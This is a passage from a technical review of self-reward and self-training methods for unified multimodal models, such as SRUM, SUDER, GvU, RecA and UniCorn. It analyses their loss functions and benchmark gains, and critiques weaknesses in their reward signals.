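SRUM uses these scores to weight the flow-matching loss, with the model's own image as the training image $x_0$. Write $u$ for the target velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, $v_\theta$ for the predicted velocity, $R$ for the map of local scores and $\alpha$ for the rescaled global score. The reward loss is

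$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{r}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha R \odot (v_\theta - u)^2\big],$$

where $\odot$ means that each position in the image is multiplied by its own score. Where the score is positive, training reduces the error and the model learns to reproduce that part of the image. Where it is negative, training increases the error and pushes the model away from what it drew.

Pushing away is risky, because a squared error has no upper limit and the model could keep lowering this loss by making its predictions worse. Jin and colleagues therefore add a reference loss with a weight $\lambda$:

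$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| v_\theta - u \|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{r}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}.$$

They describe the target of this second loss as free of artefacts, but in the equations it is the same $u$, computed from the same image. Since the two losses share a target, they can be added position by position. With $i$ for a position in the image,

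$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i (\alpha R_i + \lambda)\,(v_{\theta,i} - u_i)^2 .$$

The total weight on each region is therefore $\alpha R + \lambda$. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so training pushes the model away from its own image only where $\alpha R$ is below −0.5. If a region's score is mildly negative, the model still learns to imitate it, but less strongly. The table gives the weight for several combinations of scores.

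| Local score $R$ | Good layout ($\alpha = 1$) | Middling layout ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Worst layout ($\alpha = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, even the worst-scoring region cannot have a negative weight. With a large enough $\alpha$, a badly distorted object with a score of −0.8 trains the model away from such distortions if the picture is well composed, but if the layout is the worst possible, the model learns to imitate the object at a weight of 0.5. A bad layout alone never trains the model away from an image. SRUM is therefore mostly weighted imitation, and it actively corrects only severe flaws in otherwise well-composed images.

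Jin and colleagues give the actual scores for one of BAGEL's pictures, drawn for the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse". The layout received a perfect score, so $\alpha = 1$. The boxes labelled as the horse scored 0.95, the microwave 0.50 and the floor 0.00. The weights are

$$\text{horse: } 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, \qquad \text{microwave: } 0.50 + 0.5 = 1.00, \qquad \text{floor: } 0.00 + 0.5 = 0.50 .$$

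These figures apply where a position has only one label, because the boxes overlap in places. Training pushes the model to reproduce the horse almost three times as strongly as the floor, and doesn't push it away from anything in this picture. If the horse had been so deformed that it scored −0.8, its weight would have been −0.30.

The understanding branch's verdicts in this example also seem inconsistent. In its reason for the perfect layout score, it described the microwave as hidden from view, yet it also identified a microwave in one of the boxes. The microwave may have been partly visible, which would make the perfect score too generous, or the branch may have labelled part of the horse as a microwave. Both scores go into the loss in either case.

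### How much SRUM improves the images

The table gives average scores over the eight categories of T2I-CompBench, with Qwen2.5-VL as the grader.

| Model | Before | After SRUM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, drawing directly | 82.18 | 86.55 | 4.37 |
| BAGEL, with chain of thought | 84.46 | 88.37 | 3.91 |
| BLIP3-o | 84.66 | 85.75 | 1.09 |

Jin and colleagues report in their abstract a rise from 82.18 to 88.37, which compares the original BAGEL without chain of thought to the SRUM-trained BAGEL with it. Turning on chain of thought in the original model, which requires no training, accounts for 2.28 of the 6.19 points. SRUM adds about four points with or without chain of thought.

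For direct drawing, numeracy improved most, from 70.40 to 78.52, followed by spatial relations, three-dimensional spatial relations and complex scenes, which each gained more than five points. Texture improved by less than two points. Han and colleagues found nearly the reverse with Janus-Pro, where colour and texture improved most. BAGEL started with scores of about 88 or 89 in both of those categories, so it had less room to improve. The difference may therefore be due more to the two starting models and the different graders than to the two methods.

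BLIP3-o gained much less than BAGEL, and its texture score fell slightly. Its language model was frozen, so only the decoder could learn from the scores.

The method needs little compute. Scoring about 6,000 images took less than four hours on one H100 data-centre GPU, and training took 12.5 GPU-hours, compared with 12.4 for ordinary SFT. Jin and colleagues have released the trained model and its data, so other groups can examine the scores and repeat the tests.

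### Which parts of the reward matter

Jin and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the local scores, which rate individual regions of an image, BAGEL's T2I-CompBench result fell by 1.04 points when the model drew directly and by 0.76 with chain of thought. The method is built around fine-grained rewards, but about three quarters of the gain in direct drawing and four fifths of the gain with chain of thought remained without these scores.

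The local scores may matter more for visible detail than the averages suggest. The researchers had a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL grade BAGEL's pictures at successive steps of generation, separately for layout and detail. Training with the global score improved layout in the early steps but hardly affected detail. Training with the local scores improved detail, mostly in the later steps.

Removing the global score, replacing the graded rewards with zeros and ones, and removing the reference loss each lowered the overall result. The combined weight helps explain the effect of removing the reference loss. Without $\lambda$, a region with a neutral score has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from it, and every region with a negative score pushes the model away from its own image, even if the region's flaws are minor. Jin and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and chose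 0.5 because it gave the best results on T2I-CompBench. The main results use the same benchmark, so they may be slightly optimistic.

### What the same images teach without rewards

Han and colleagues' study left open how much a model gains simply from training on its own images. In a relevant control, Jin and colleagues compared SRUM with BAGEL trained by ordinary SFT on the same self-generated images, which amounts to giving every region a weight of 1. They used T2I-ReasonBench, a set of prompts that require reasoning, such as working out what an idiom means before drawing it. BAGEL generated the images without chain of thought in this test.

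| Prompt type | BAGEL | SFT without rewards | SRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 49.70 | 50.53 | 52.85 |
| Idioms | 34.46 | 39.43 | 40.51 |
| Scientific | 47.52 | 47.45 | 47.83 |
| Text in images | 43.59 | 44.08 | 45.83 |
| Overall | 43.82 | 45.37 | 46.75 |

SRUM raised the overall score by 2.93 points, and SFT without rewards raised it by 1.55, so the self-judge's scores account for only about half of the improvement. For idioms, SFT alone achieved more than four fifths of the gain, whereas for entities and text most of the gain came from adding the rewards. Neither method improved scores much on scientific prompts.

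The control may have worked so well because BAGEL generated the training images with chain of thought but took this test without it. Plain SFT may therefore have taught it to draw directly some of what it could previously draw only after reasoning in words. Niu and colleagues got a similar effect when they deleted BAGEL's reasoning and trained it on the resulting images. This can't explain all of SRUM's effect, since BAGEL also improved on T2I-CompBench when it used chain of thought both before and after training. But the main T2I-CompBench comparison has no control without rewards, so it is unknown how much of the four-point gain comes from the model's judgement.

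On GenEval, the rewards seem to have done more to prevent losses from SFT than to improve BAGEL. SFT without rewards lowered BAGEL's score for positioning objects from 0.64 to 0.59 and its counting score from 0.81 to 0.79, although it raised its colour score from 0.88 to 0.92. With SRUM, positioning stayed at 0.64 and counting rose to 0.83, but no category moved by more than 0.02 from the original model. The counting gain was much smaller than BAGEL's numeracy gain on T2I-CompBench. Transfer between kinds of knowledge looked better, as training BAGEL on one of the three groups of prompts in WISE generally improved its scores on the other two.

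Some failures remained after training. One prompt assigned the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to an apple, a banana and a watermelon, and asked for the fruit that matches 1 + 3 − 2 + 1. The answer is 3, so the picture should show a watermelon, but BAGEL drew an apple. Jin and colleagues attribute the error to the language model's failure to solve the sum. A judge that also could not solve the sum would have no basis for marking the apple as wrong.

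## Can a model be rewarded without asking it for a verdict?

A model's verdicts are of little use as a reward when it approves nearly every image, as Show-o does. But its understanding branch also assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can give it a generated image and measure how probable the original prompt would be as a description. That probability can replace the verdict as the reward, since the prompt should be fairly probable if the image matches it.

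### Scoring an image by the likelihood of its prompt

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, built a reward on this idea, in a method known as SUDER. They treat drawing from text and describing an image as inverse tasks, so that each can score the other. Let $T$ be a prompt of $|T|$ tokens and $I$ an image generated from it. The reward for the image is

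$$R_{\text{gen}}(I) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\log \pi_\theta\big(T_i \mid I, T_{<i}\big),$$

where $T_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. In the other direction, the model writes a caption $C$ for an existing image $V$ of $|V|$ tokens, and the reward for the caption is

$$R_{\text{und}}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log \pi_\theta\big(V_j \mid C, V_{<j}\big).$$

The caption reward suits models that predict images token by token, such as Janus-Pro, the model Hong and colleagues trained. A flow model doesn't produce token probabilities for an image.

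Suppose that the prompt is "three yellow kites" and that each word is one token. Image A shows three yellow kites and image B shows four. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Token | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| yellow | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| kites | 0.90 | 0.90 |

$$R(A) = \tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.40 + \ln 0.50 + \ln 0.90) \approx -0.57, \qquad R(B) = \tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.10 + \ln 0.50 + \ln 0.90) \approx -1.03 .$$

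Image A scores higher, and the difference comes entirely from the word "three". Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking, because both images have the same prompt. The division also cancels out of a GRPO advantage, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Its only effect is to put prompts of different lengths on a similar scale.

For each input, Hong and colleagues sampled eight outputs, took the ones with the highest and lowest rewards, and trained on the pair with SimPO, a relative of DPO:

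$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|Y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(Y^+|X) - \frac{\beta}{|Y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(Y^-|X) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ are the preferred and rejected outputs, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the model should favor the preferred one. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. The reward also sets no minimum score for the preferred image. If all eight images are wrong, the model still learns to prefer the most probable one, whereas Han and colleagues set such prompts aside.

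The training data were 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench and 5,600 unrelated images from JourneyDB and COCO, a collection of photographs. After five passes over the data, Janus-Pro's average on T2I-CompBench rose from 39.0 to 50.7. Shape rose from 34.9 to 57.9 and texture from 48.5 to 72.9, while spatial relations gained less than five points. On GenEval, which supplied none of the training prompts, the overall score rose from 0.79 to 0.84 and counting from 0.57 to 0.70. Han and colleagues gained 8 points on T2I-CompBench++ using verdicts with the same family of models, but they measured a much lower starting score for colour (53 against 64), so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

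Hong and colleagues also trained each direction alone.

| Training | Colour | Shape | Texture | HallusionBench | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 34.9 | 48.5 | 37.0 | 74.0 |
| Captions only | 53.1 | 33.6 | 41.4 | 38.9 | 81.4 |
| Images only | 78.2 | 57.9 | 72.7 | 37.3 | 77.3 |
| Both | 77.7 | 57.6 | 72.9 | 38.9 | 81.5 |

The last two columns show results on two tests of understanding, HallusionBench, which checks for false claims about images, and LLaVABench, which uses open-ended questions. Training only on images raised the LLaVABench score by 3.3 points, which is a case of co-improvement. Training only on captions damaged image generation. The colour score fell by 11 points, which is more than the slight degradation Hong and colleagues describe. On four other understanding tests, the model trained in both directions scored within half a point of the original.

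When they instead trained two copies of the model, one for each task, and froze each in turn to score the other, both copies beat the single model. They attribute this to each copy being better at its own task and so giving better rewards. Using separate copies may have helped just as much by preventing caption training from damaging the generator.

### The same reward as a geometric mean

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, arrived at nearly the same quantity. Their method, GvU, rewards an image with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $L$ prompt tokens:

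$$P(T \mid I) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_\theta(T_j \mid I, T_{<j})\Big)^{1/L}.$$

This is the exponential of SUDER's image reward. The two kite pictures would score 0.56 and 0.36, and both formulas rank any set of candidates in the same order. Pan and colleagues describe the reward as token-level and fine-grained, but the formula combines all the tokens into one number per image. If the word "three" is improbable, that number falls and training makes the whole image less likely, with no indication of which part is wrong. SRUM's reward is finer-grained because it scores regions of the image separately.

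GvU's base model is X-Omni, which predicts image tokens with a language model and turns them into pixels with a diffusion decoder. *ReasonUni* (2026), a later reconstruction method built on X-Omni, notes that the model uses one codebook for both input and generated images. The training set is 50,000 text prompts with no images. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images and the understanding branch computes $P(T\mid I)$ for each. GRPO then updates the generator through LoRA adapters, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In Pan and colleagues' equations, the reward comes from the weights $\theta$ being trained, so GvU has a shared judge.

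X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its DPG-Bench score from 84.08 to 85.68. On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with at least three objects per prompt, its score rose from 0.282 to 0.404. Pan and colleagues report this 12-point gain as 43.3%, which is the relative increase. Scores on prompts that combine position and count rose from 0.150 to 0.525, but plain counting fell from 0.500 to 0.400, a difference of four images, since each category has 40 prompts.

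Pan and colleagues then repeated the training on a weaker version of X-Omni, which understood images about as well as the regular one but scored only 0.21 on GenEval. Training raised its score by 138%, to 0.50. They conclude that the reward is more effective when the gap between understanding and generation is wider. This is plausible and fits the general rationale for self-reward, but a weak generator has more room to improve under almost any training, and the experiment did not compare this reward with another.

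The evidence that generation and understanding improve together is thin. GvU left the model's overall score on MMT-Bench, a broad test of visual understanding, almost unchanged (49.76 to 49.92). Pan and colleagues highlight five subtasks that improved, including visual illusions, where the score rose from 45.57 to 50.63. Since the overall score barely moved, scores on other subtasks must have fallen. Scores on five of the six other understanding benchmarks also fell slightly.

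### What a high likelihood can hide

Hong and colleagues call their reward "unbiased", meaning only that it always measures the same original input, however long the sampled outputs are, and that this should reduce the bias towards long answers that many reward models have. The claim is trivially true for images, because Janus-Pro's images all have the same number of tokens, but it is doubtful for captions. The formula doesn't directly reward length, but a longer caption can mention more of the image and so make the image more probable. None of the main experiments measures caption length or compares this bias with that of another reward.

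A more serious worry is language habit. "Green broccoli" is a common phrase and "yellow broccoli" a rare one, so a model may expect the word "green" whatever the image shows. Part of this problem disappears when the method compares images for one prompt. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, Bayes' rule would give

$$\log p(T\mid I) = \log p(T) + \log\frac{p(I \mid T)}{p(I)} .$$

The first term is the probability of the prompt text, which is the same for every image in the group. A familiar phrase raises all the scores equally and does not change the ranking, so the objection that such rewards simply favour common phrases is wrong for both SUDER and GvU.

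Habit also narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad images. If the model gives "green" a high probability before "broccoli" almost regardless of the picture, an image of yellow broccoli loses very little reward for the prompt "green broccoli". Small chance differences then decide how the images rank, but SimPO still pairs the top image with the bottom one, and GRPO still divides by the small spread in scores. Hong and colleagues suspect that their rewards are noisy, and they offer this as the reason SimPO did slightly better than GRPO.

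Pan and colleagues deleted words for count, colour or region from the prompts and recomputed the reward for the same images. The reward fell each time, most of all for region words, and they take this as proof that it tracks fine details. The test can't establish that, because deleting words also changes the first term in the equation, and a shortened phrase may be less probable simply because it reads less naturally. A better test would keep the image and swap "three" for "four" in the prompt, or keep the prompt and replace the image with a blank one. Neither paper's main experiments include such a test.

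The second term in the equation has its own weakness because it measures how strongly the image and the prompt belong together, not how good the image is. If the three kites in image A fly over a crowded beach, a natural caption might well begin with the beach, so the probability of "three" as the opening word could drop from 0.40 to 0.08. The reward for A would then be about −1.11. Image B, which wrongly shows four kites against an empty sky, would get the higher reward of −1.03 because it is easier to caption. Short prompts are especially prone to this problem because they don't specify the background.

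GvU's rewards suggest that the effect could be large. The regular X-Omni started with a reward of 0.045, so a typical prompt token had a probability of about 4.5%. Most of the probability went to other words, some of which would also have described the picture correctly. For generation, Hong, Pan and their colleagues used only benchmarks that test whether the image matches the prompt, so a drift towards plain, crude or stereotyped pictures could go unnoticed. The benchmarks do show that the rewards contain real information about objects, colours and positions, since separate scorers found large improvements there.

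### From image to text and back

Another way to avoid verdicts is to start with an image, have the model describe it, draw a new image from the description, and compare the two images. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, call their version UAE. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is a caption. The reward for an original image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is

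$$R(x,\hat{x}) = \cos\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(x),\, f_{\text{CLIP}}(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP, a separate network that turns an image into a vector representing its content. CLIP stays frozen and is strictly speaking an external judge, though one that compares images and never sees a prompt.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to Janus-Pro and to UniWorld, which, like BLIP3-o, pairs a language model with a diffusion decoder. They used GRPO with only 1,000 images and four samples for each. In UniWorld they trained the language model and froze the decoder, although they describe the two halves as evolving together. The decoder receives the language model's final internal state, not just the words of the caption. If the model computes that state with the original image still in its input, details can reach the decoder without appearing in the caption.

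Janus-Pro's GenEval score rose from 80.0 to 84.3 and its DPG-Bench score from 84.2 to 88.9. UniWorld rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on GenEval without rewritten prompts. (The paper's introduction gives the starting score as 0.73, which makes the gain look twice as large.)

Captions grew steadily longer during training, even though the model was not instructed to write long ones. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign of richer understanding, but one would also expect longer captions when every recoverable detail is rewarded. On MMT-Bench, the overall score of UniWorld's language model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, went from 56.3 to 56.5. Localisation rose by 7.0 points, but reading text in images fell by 6.2 and document understanding by 11.6. A likely reason for the drops is that two pictures of a document can have similar CLIP vectors even if their text differs.

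The most striking gains were in small-object detection, which rose from 5% to 45%, and in recognising the same person in different images, which rose from 15% to 75%. Both starting scores are well below what random guessing would get (27% and 26%), so the model may have had trouble with the answer format. Training could have fixed that as well as improving its visual perception.

Any round trip can reward a model for two errors that cancel. Suppose the model calls every scarf a "shawl" in its captions and draws a scarf whenever the prompt contains the word "shawl". The reconstruction is perfect and the reward is high, yet a user who asks for a shawl gets a scarf. SUDER and GvU have a similar weakness. If a model confuses two textures, an image with the wrong one can still get a high likelihood, and training then strengthens the confusion.

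Yan and colleagues partly tested for this. They scored reconstructions of 100 images with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two vision networks not used in the reward, and the scores were about 10 points higher than UniWorld's. This makes it unlikely that the model only exploited quirks of CLIP, but it doesn't rule out cancelling errors, which would produce a good reconstruction under any measure. A more relevant test had four commercial language models compare captions directly. They preferred UAE's captions to those of the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 76.3% of cases on average, so the captions had not turned into a private code. But the judges disagreed widely when comparing UAE's captions with GPT-4o's. UAE won 89.4% of comparisons with one judge and 21.2% with another. The judges may also simply prefer longer captions.

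SUDER and GvU include no such test in their main experiments. Their gains on external benchmarks are indirect evidence that shared errors did not dominate, at least for common objects and attributes. A direct test would need images that people or reliable detectors had marked as wrong, and would check how often the reward ranks them first.

### Rebuilding an image without words

A caption leaves out most of what is in an image. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, give the example of broccoli: captions rarely mention its colour, so a model learns that broccoli is green and can fail to draw a yellow one that it would easily recognise. Their method, RecA, skips the caption. The model's understanding encoder turns an image into feature vectors $h_v$, and the model must rebuild the image from these vectors and a fixed instruction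 such as "Describe the image in detail":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RecA}} = \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\text{concat}(t_{\text{template}}, h_v)),\; I\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the unified model, $I$ is the original image, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's usual generation loss. RecA is therefore a training loss, not a reward, and needs no sampling, ranking or reinforcement learning. Where the two branches have separate weights, Xie and colleagues freeze the understanding branch. Where the branches share weights, they add an ordinary image-to-text loss to preserve understanding. After training, the model works from text prompts as before.

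Using the original image as the target also limits the harm when the encoder misses a detail. If the encoder doesn't capture whether a fabric is velvet or satin, the vectors won't specify which to draw, but the original image still shows the right one. The model may learn nothing about the difference, but it isn't rewarded for drawing the wrong fabric.

The table gives GenEval scores before and after RecA for four models. OpenUni joins a language model to a diffusion decoder, and Harmon fills in masked parts of an image step by step.

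| Model | Overall | Counting | Position | Colour of each object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 66.2 → 72.3 | 61.9 → 66.8 | 27.3 → 37.4 | 52.3 → 56.8 |
| OpenUni | 61.9 → 74.1 | 51.9 → 52.3 | 23.3 → 43.8 | 41.6 → 70.3 |
| Harmon | 72.9 → 85.7 | 68.7 → 71.4 | 44.9 → 75.7 | 51.1 → 76.6 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 → 82.4 | 79.9 → 80.3 | 51.3 → 60.8 | 63.4 → 72.6 |

The improvement is mostly in position and colour, and three of the four models hardly got better at counting. Harmon's training took only 27 GPU-hours. Some of the improvement may come from imitating better models, because the training images included pictures made by Midjourney and FLUX, two strong image generators. Xie and colleagues left GPT-4o images out of their main experiments because such data can inflate GenEval scores; adding them raised Harmon's score from 0.86 to 0.90.

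### Locating each phrase

*Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Park and Han, 2026) uses another signal from the understanding branch, its attention weights. When a transformer processes an image with its caption, each word has attention weights over the parts of the image, and for a phrase such as "a checkered car" these weights tend to concentrate on the car. Park and Han convert them into a soft mask for each noun phrase. They collect attention maps from every layer, remove image positions that attract attention whatever the phrase, and combine the eight maps that are strongest and most concentrated.

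The masks then guide the generation branch in two ways. A contrastive loss compares what the model is drawing in each phrase's region with the original image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_p^G, z_p^U)/\tau)}{\sum_{q=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(z_p^G, z_q^U)/\tau)} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of phrases, $z_p^G$ summarises the generated content in the region of phrase $p$, $z_p^U$ summarises the same region of the original, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when the car's region resembles the original car and not another object, such as the original flowers. This discourages the model from blending objects. The other mechanism, which Park and Han call a scaffold, adds a rough map of the phrases to the generator's internal features. Training uses this map less often over time, and the finished model works without it.

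This method learns from about 70,000 pairs of images and captions made with GPT-4o, whereas SUDER and GvU learn from the model's own images. Because the correct content comes from outside and the model supplies only the locations, Park and Han compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs. They used GenEval2, which has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each. The scores below are geometric means, which penalise an image heavily for missing any requirement.

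| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Structural Self-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o, 4 billion parameters | 11.78 | 13.00 | 16.13 |
| BLIP3-o, 8 billion parameters | 13.50 | 14.86 | 16.47 |
| BAGEL | 19.65 | 26.47 | 27.33 |

The masks contributed most of the gain for the smaller BLIP3-o but less than 1 point for BAGEL, where the data contributed nearly 7. BAGEL trained with RecA scored 25.52 on the same test, which confirms RecA's benefit outside its developers' experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-4o pairs did slightly better.

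Park and Han also tested the signal more directly than the other groups did. They replaced the model's masks with ones from Grounded-SAM, an external segmentation system, and trained the smaller BLIP3-o again. It scored 16.84 with the external masks, 16.05 with its own and 13.35 with none, so its own masks produced 77% of the gain that the external masks did. Assigning phrases to the wrong regions of the scaffold lowered the score with its own masks to 14.69, so correct placement matters. These were single runs, but the differences exceed the usual variation between runs.

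Three people who did not know which model had made each image then judged images for 80 prompts per model. Structural Self-Teaching met 4.4 percentage points more of the individual requirements than ordinary fine-tuning with BLIP3-o, and 7.0 more with BAGEL. The share of images that met every requirement also rose, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Park and Han acknowledge that the masks contain errors they can't identify without correct labels for each phrase, and are poor at separating exact numbers of objects.

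## Can a model also invent its own prompts and questions?

The methods described so far start from material that people prepared, such as the prompts of T2I-CompBench or a collection of photographs, which limits what a model can practise. In two projects from 2026, a unified model sets its own tasks and judges the results. Both projects report better images, and one also reports better understanding. However, people still wrote the instructions for what kinds of task to set, and one of the projects needs 10,000 outside images.

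### How UniCorn produces its training data

*UniCorn*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, gives one model three roles, each with its own instructions. The main experiments use BAGEL.

As the Proposer, BAGEL writes image prompts. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into ten categories, including counting, spatial reasoning, text in images, portraits and natural science, and wrote rules for each. BAGEL writes a first batch and picks the best prompt as an example to include in the instructions for later ones. It periodically assesses a sample of the prompts written so far and builds new examples from them.

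As the Solver, BAGEL generates eight images for each of 5,000 prompts, varying the random seed and how closely the image follows the prompt. As the Judge, it writes out its reasons and then scores each image from 0 to 10 against a rubric for the category. If the best of the eight images scores below 7, the method drops the prompt. About 5,000 prompts remained for training, so either the Judge passed nearly all of them or the Proposer wrote more than the paper reports.

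Simple rules then turn the records of these exchanges into four kinds of training example:

| Kind | Input | Target | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Prompt | Highest-scoring image | 5,000 |
| Captioning | Highest-scoring image | Original prompt | 5,000 |
| Judgement | Prompt and image | The Judge's reasons and score | 3,000 |
| Reflection | Prompt, lower-scoring image and its judgement | Highest-scoring image | 1,000 |

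Let $T$ be a prompt, $I$ an image, $I^*$ the highest-scoring image, $I_l$ a lower-scoring one and $J$ a judgement. The training objective is the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(I^*|T) + \log \pi_\theta(T|I^*) + \log \pi_\theta(J|I,T) + \log \pi_\theta(I^*|I_l,T,J)\big].$$

For BAGEL, the two image terms are in practice squared errors on the flow velocities, and the two text terms are next-token losses weighted a tenth as much. Training took 600 steps, or about seven hours on eight H800 GPUs.

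Han, Fang and colleagues present a derivation meant to guarantee that the text tasks help the overall objective. It shows that the four terms are parts of one joint distribution over prompts, images and judgements. This holds for any data, so the derivation can't show that the judgements are right.

A false accept does more damage here than in plain SFT. If the Judge approves an image of four kites for the prompt "three kites", the generation example teaches the model to draw four, and the captioning example teaches it to describe four kites as three. The paper's sample data may contain such a case, where the prompt asks for a glass turtle with patterns of red lines on its shell. The Judge gives the image 10 out of 10 even though its written reasons describe red and blue lines. The same image appears as a captioning example with the original prompt as its target.

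### What UniCorn gained

The TIIF benchmark tests how well a model follows instructions, using a short and a long version of each prompt. The OneIG benchmark averages separate scores for alignment with the prompt, text in images, reasoning, style and diversity.

| Benchmark | BAGEL | After UniCorn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short prompts | 71.0 | 74.7 | +3.7 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 71.8 | 72.9 | +1.1 |
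| DPG-Bench | 84.0 | 86.8 | +2.8 |
| T2I-CompBench | 82.2 | 88.5 | +6.3 |
| WISE | 50.0 | 55.0 | +5.0 |
| OneIG | 36.1 | 42.6 | +6.5 |
| GenEval | 78 | 82 | +4 |

The paper's headline TIIF score of 73.8 is the average of the two versions. The T2I-CompBench result is the most impressive, because BAGEL's starting score is the same as in the SRUM experiments. SRUM trained BAGEL on that benchmark's own prompts and reached 86.55 when BAGEL generated images directly. UniCorn scored about two points higher by training on prompts BAGEL wrote itself.

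About two thirds of the OneIG gain comes from text in images, where the score rose from 24.4 to 46.8. Numeracy on T2I-CompBench rose from 70.4 to 83.5, but the trained model still failed on hard prompts with several counts and on a prompt for a bed without a cat. Han, Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of supervising counting and negation through self-play. The GenEval result needs more caution because Thawkar and colleagues measured the untrained BAGEL at 82, the same score as UniCorn's version after training.

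Understanding hardly changed, and the paper reports no significant gain. MMMU rose from 52.8 to 53.8 and MMVP from 69.3 to 70.0, while MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, fell from 84.6 to 84.1. On MME, the perception score fell from 1,685 to 1,660 and the cognition score from 696 to 677.

The captioning, judgement and reflection examples seem to matter mainly for preserving BAGEL's image understanding. Training on the generation examples alone reduced MMBench to 24.3 and MMVP to 7.1, although the score on short TIIF prompts still rose to 72.3. Leaving out any one of the other three kinds lowered the TIIF score by less than a point. No experiment replaced the Judge's choice of images with a random one, so it is unclear how much its scores help, as it was for the simpler accept-and-reject method.

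The recipe also worked on Janus-Pro, raising its WISE score from 35 to 42. On most tests, BAGEL gained about as much from data that a much larger outside model had built.

### From text to image and back to text

Han, Fang and colleagues also tested the trained model on UniCycle, their benchmark of questions about a model's own pictures. The questions belong to 1,401 items adapted from TIIF, and the model answers each one separately. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote the questions, and human annotators checked them. A judge compares each answer with the prompt and a reference answer and gives it a score $s_k$, which is 0 or 1 except for questions about written text, where it is the share of words recovered. If $\mathcal{Q}(T)$ is the set of questions for prompt $T$, the two overall scores are

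$$\text{Soft}(T) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}(T)|}\sum_{k} s_k, \qquad \text{Hard}(T) = \mathbb{I}\big[s_k = 1 \text{ for all } k\big].$$

An item with three correct answers out of four gets a soft score of 0.75 and a hard score of 0. UniCorn raised BAGEL's average hard score from 36.6 to 46.5 and its soft score from 58.2 to 66.6. Janus-Pro's hard score was only 9.9.

These gains are weaker evidence of better images than they may appear. The judge never receives the image, so a model asked for three kites can draw four, answer "three", and still get full marks. UniCorn's captioning examples also train nearly the same skill being tested, since they teach the model to reproduce the original prompt from its own image. The paper's main text names Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, but an appendix describes the unified model itself as the judge.

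### Questions about unlabelled images

In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, the model writes questions about existing images instead of prompts for new ones. Thawkar and colleagues collected 10,000 images from five public datasets and discarded all captions and labels. They trained BAGEL, BLIP3-o and VARGPT-v1.1, which predicts image tokens one after another. The role names differ from UniCorn's. The Solver answers questions and judges images, and a separate Generator draws images.

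For each image, the Proposer writes three candidate questions. The Solver answers each one seven times, with a different opening instruction each time, such as "You are a visual analyst examining this image." If $p_c$ is the share of the seven answers that equal $c$, the disagreement among them is the entropy

$$H_{\text{sc}} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

Seven identical answers give an entropy of 0. If five answers are "three" and two are "four", the entropy is about 0.60. The Proposer gets the highest reward for questions that produce moderate disagreement, because unanimous answers suggest a question is too easy and widely scattered ones suggest it is too hard.

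A model can also give the same answer seven times while being unsure of it. The Proposer's reward therefore includes a second measure, Solver Token Entropy. The method computes how widely the Solver spreads its probability over possible tokens at each of the first five positions in an answer, and takes the highest value. It then ranks this value against those of 128 recent questions. It treats a high rank as a sign of difficulty and raises the Proposer's reward.

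The Solver's own reward is simpler. It earns more for agreeing with the majority answer, and loses some for vague or long-winded replies.

To train the Generator, the Solver captions a real image, and the Generator draws three new images from the caption. The Solver then answers the same questions about the real image and each new one. The reward is

$$R_g = 0.65\,S_{\text{fid}} + 0.20\,S_{\text{cyc}} + 0.10\,S_{\text{div}} - 0.20\,S_{\text{ctr}},$$

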